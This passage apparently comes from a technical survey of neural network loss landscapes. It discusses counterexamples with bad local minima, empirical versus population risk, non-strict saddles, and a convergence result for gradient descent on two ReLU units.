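These counterexamples rule out a general theorem that every local minimum of an ordinary nonlinear network is global. The tanh example rules it out even for networks with very wide layers. A positive result must either restrict the data, the activation or the region of weights, or establish a weaker property, such as the absence of bad valleys.

Proving that a bad minimum exists does not show how often training reaches it. At the minima that copy linear regression, every hidden unit can be active on every example, which is unusual for a random start when there are many units and varied data. If a network's training loss settles exactly at the linear-regression loss, the network may be at such a minimum, and checking which units are active on each example would help confirm it. The teacher–student experiments are stronger evidence of a practical problem,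 because ordinary gradient descent from standard starts usually failed for the larger networks. But those networks had at most 20 neurons and fixed output weights, and the losses at the bad minima were low.

A loss can have a benign landscape when averaged over infinitely many inputs and still have bad local minima on a finite sample. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies a loss with kinks whose average over Gaussian data is benign. On a finite sample, the loss has a bad local minimum with probability at least 0.136 in the limit of large samples. These minima lie close to the saddles of the Gaussian average, and the distance shrinks as the sample grows.

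A long plateau is also weak evidence of a local minimum. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) mentions a few studies in which stochastic gradient descent ended at non-strict saddles instead of minima.

Training can still succeed despite such failures. For two ReLU units and a linear target, Tinaz and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random weights converges to a global minimum with high probability, even though there is a continuum of non-strict saddles. The number of training examples only has to be a constant multiple of the number of inputs. The proof tracks the weights through training and shows that they turn towards a and −a before they grow, which keeps them away from the saddles.

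The theorem assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. With random signs, half of the experimental runs got stuck. If both output weights are positive, the network can't produce negative outputs, so its loss can't fall below ¼, and the best fit without negative outputs is a bad local minimum. With more hidden units, the output weights are unlikely to all start with the same sign, and training usually reached a global minimum.
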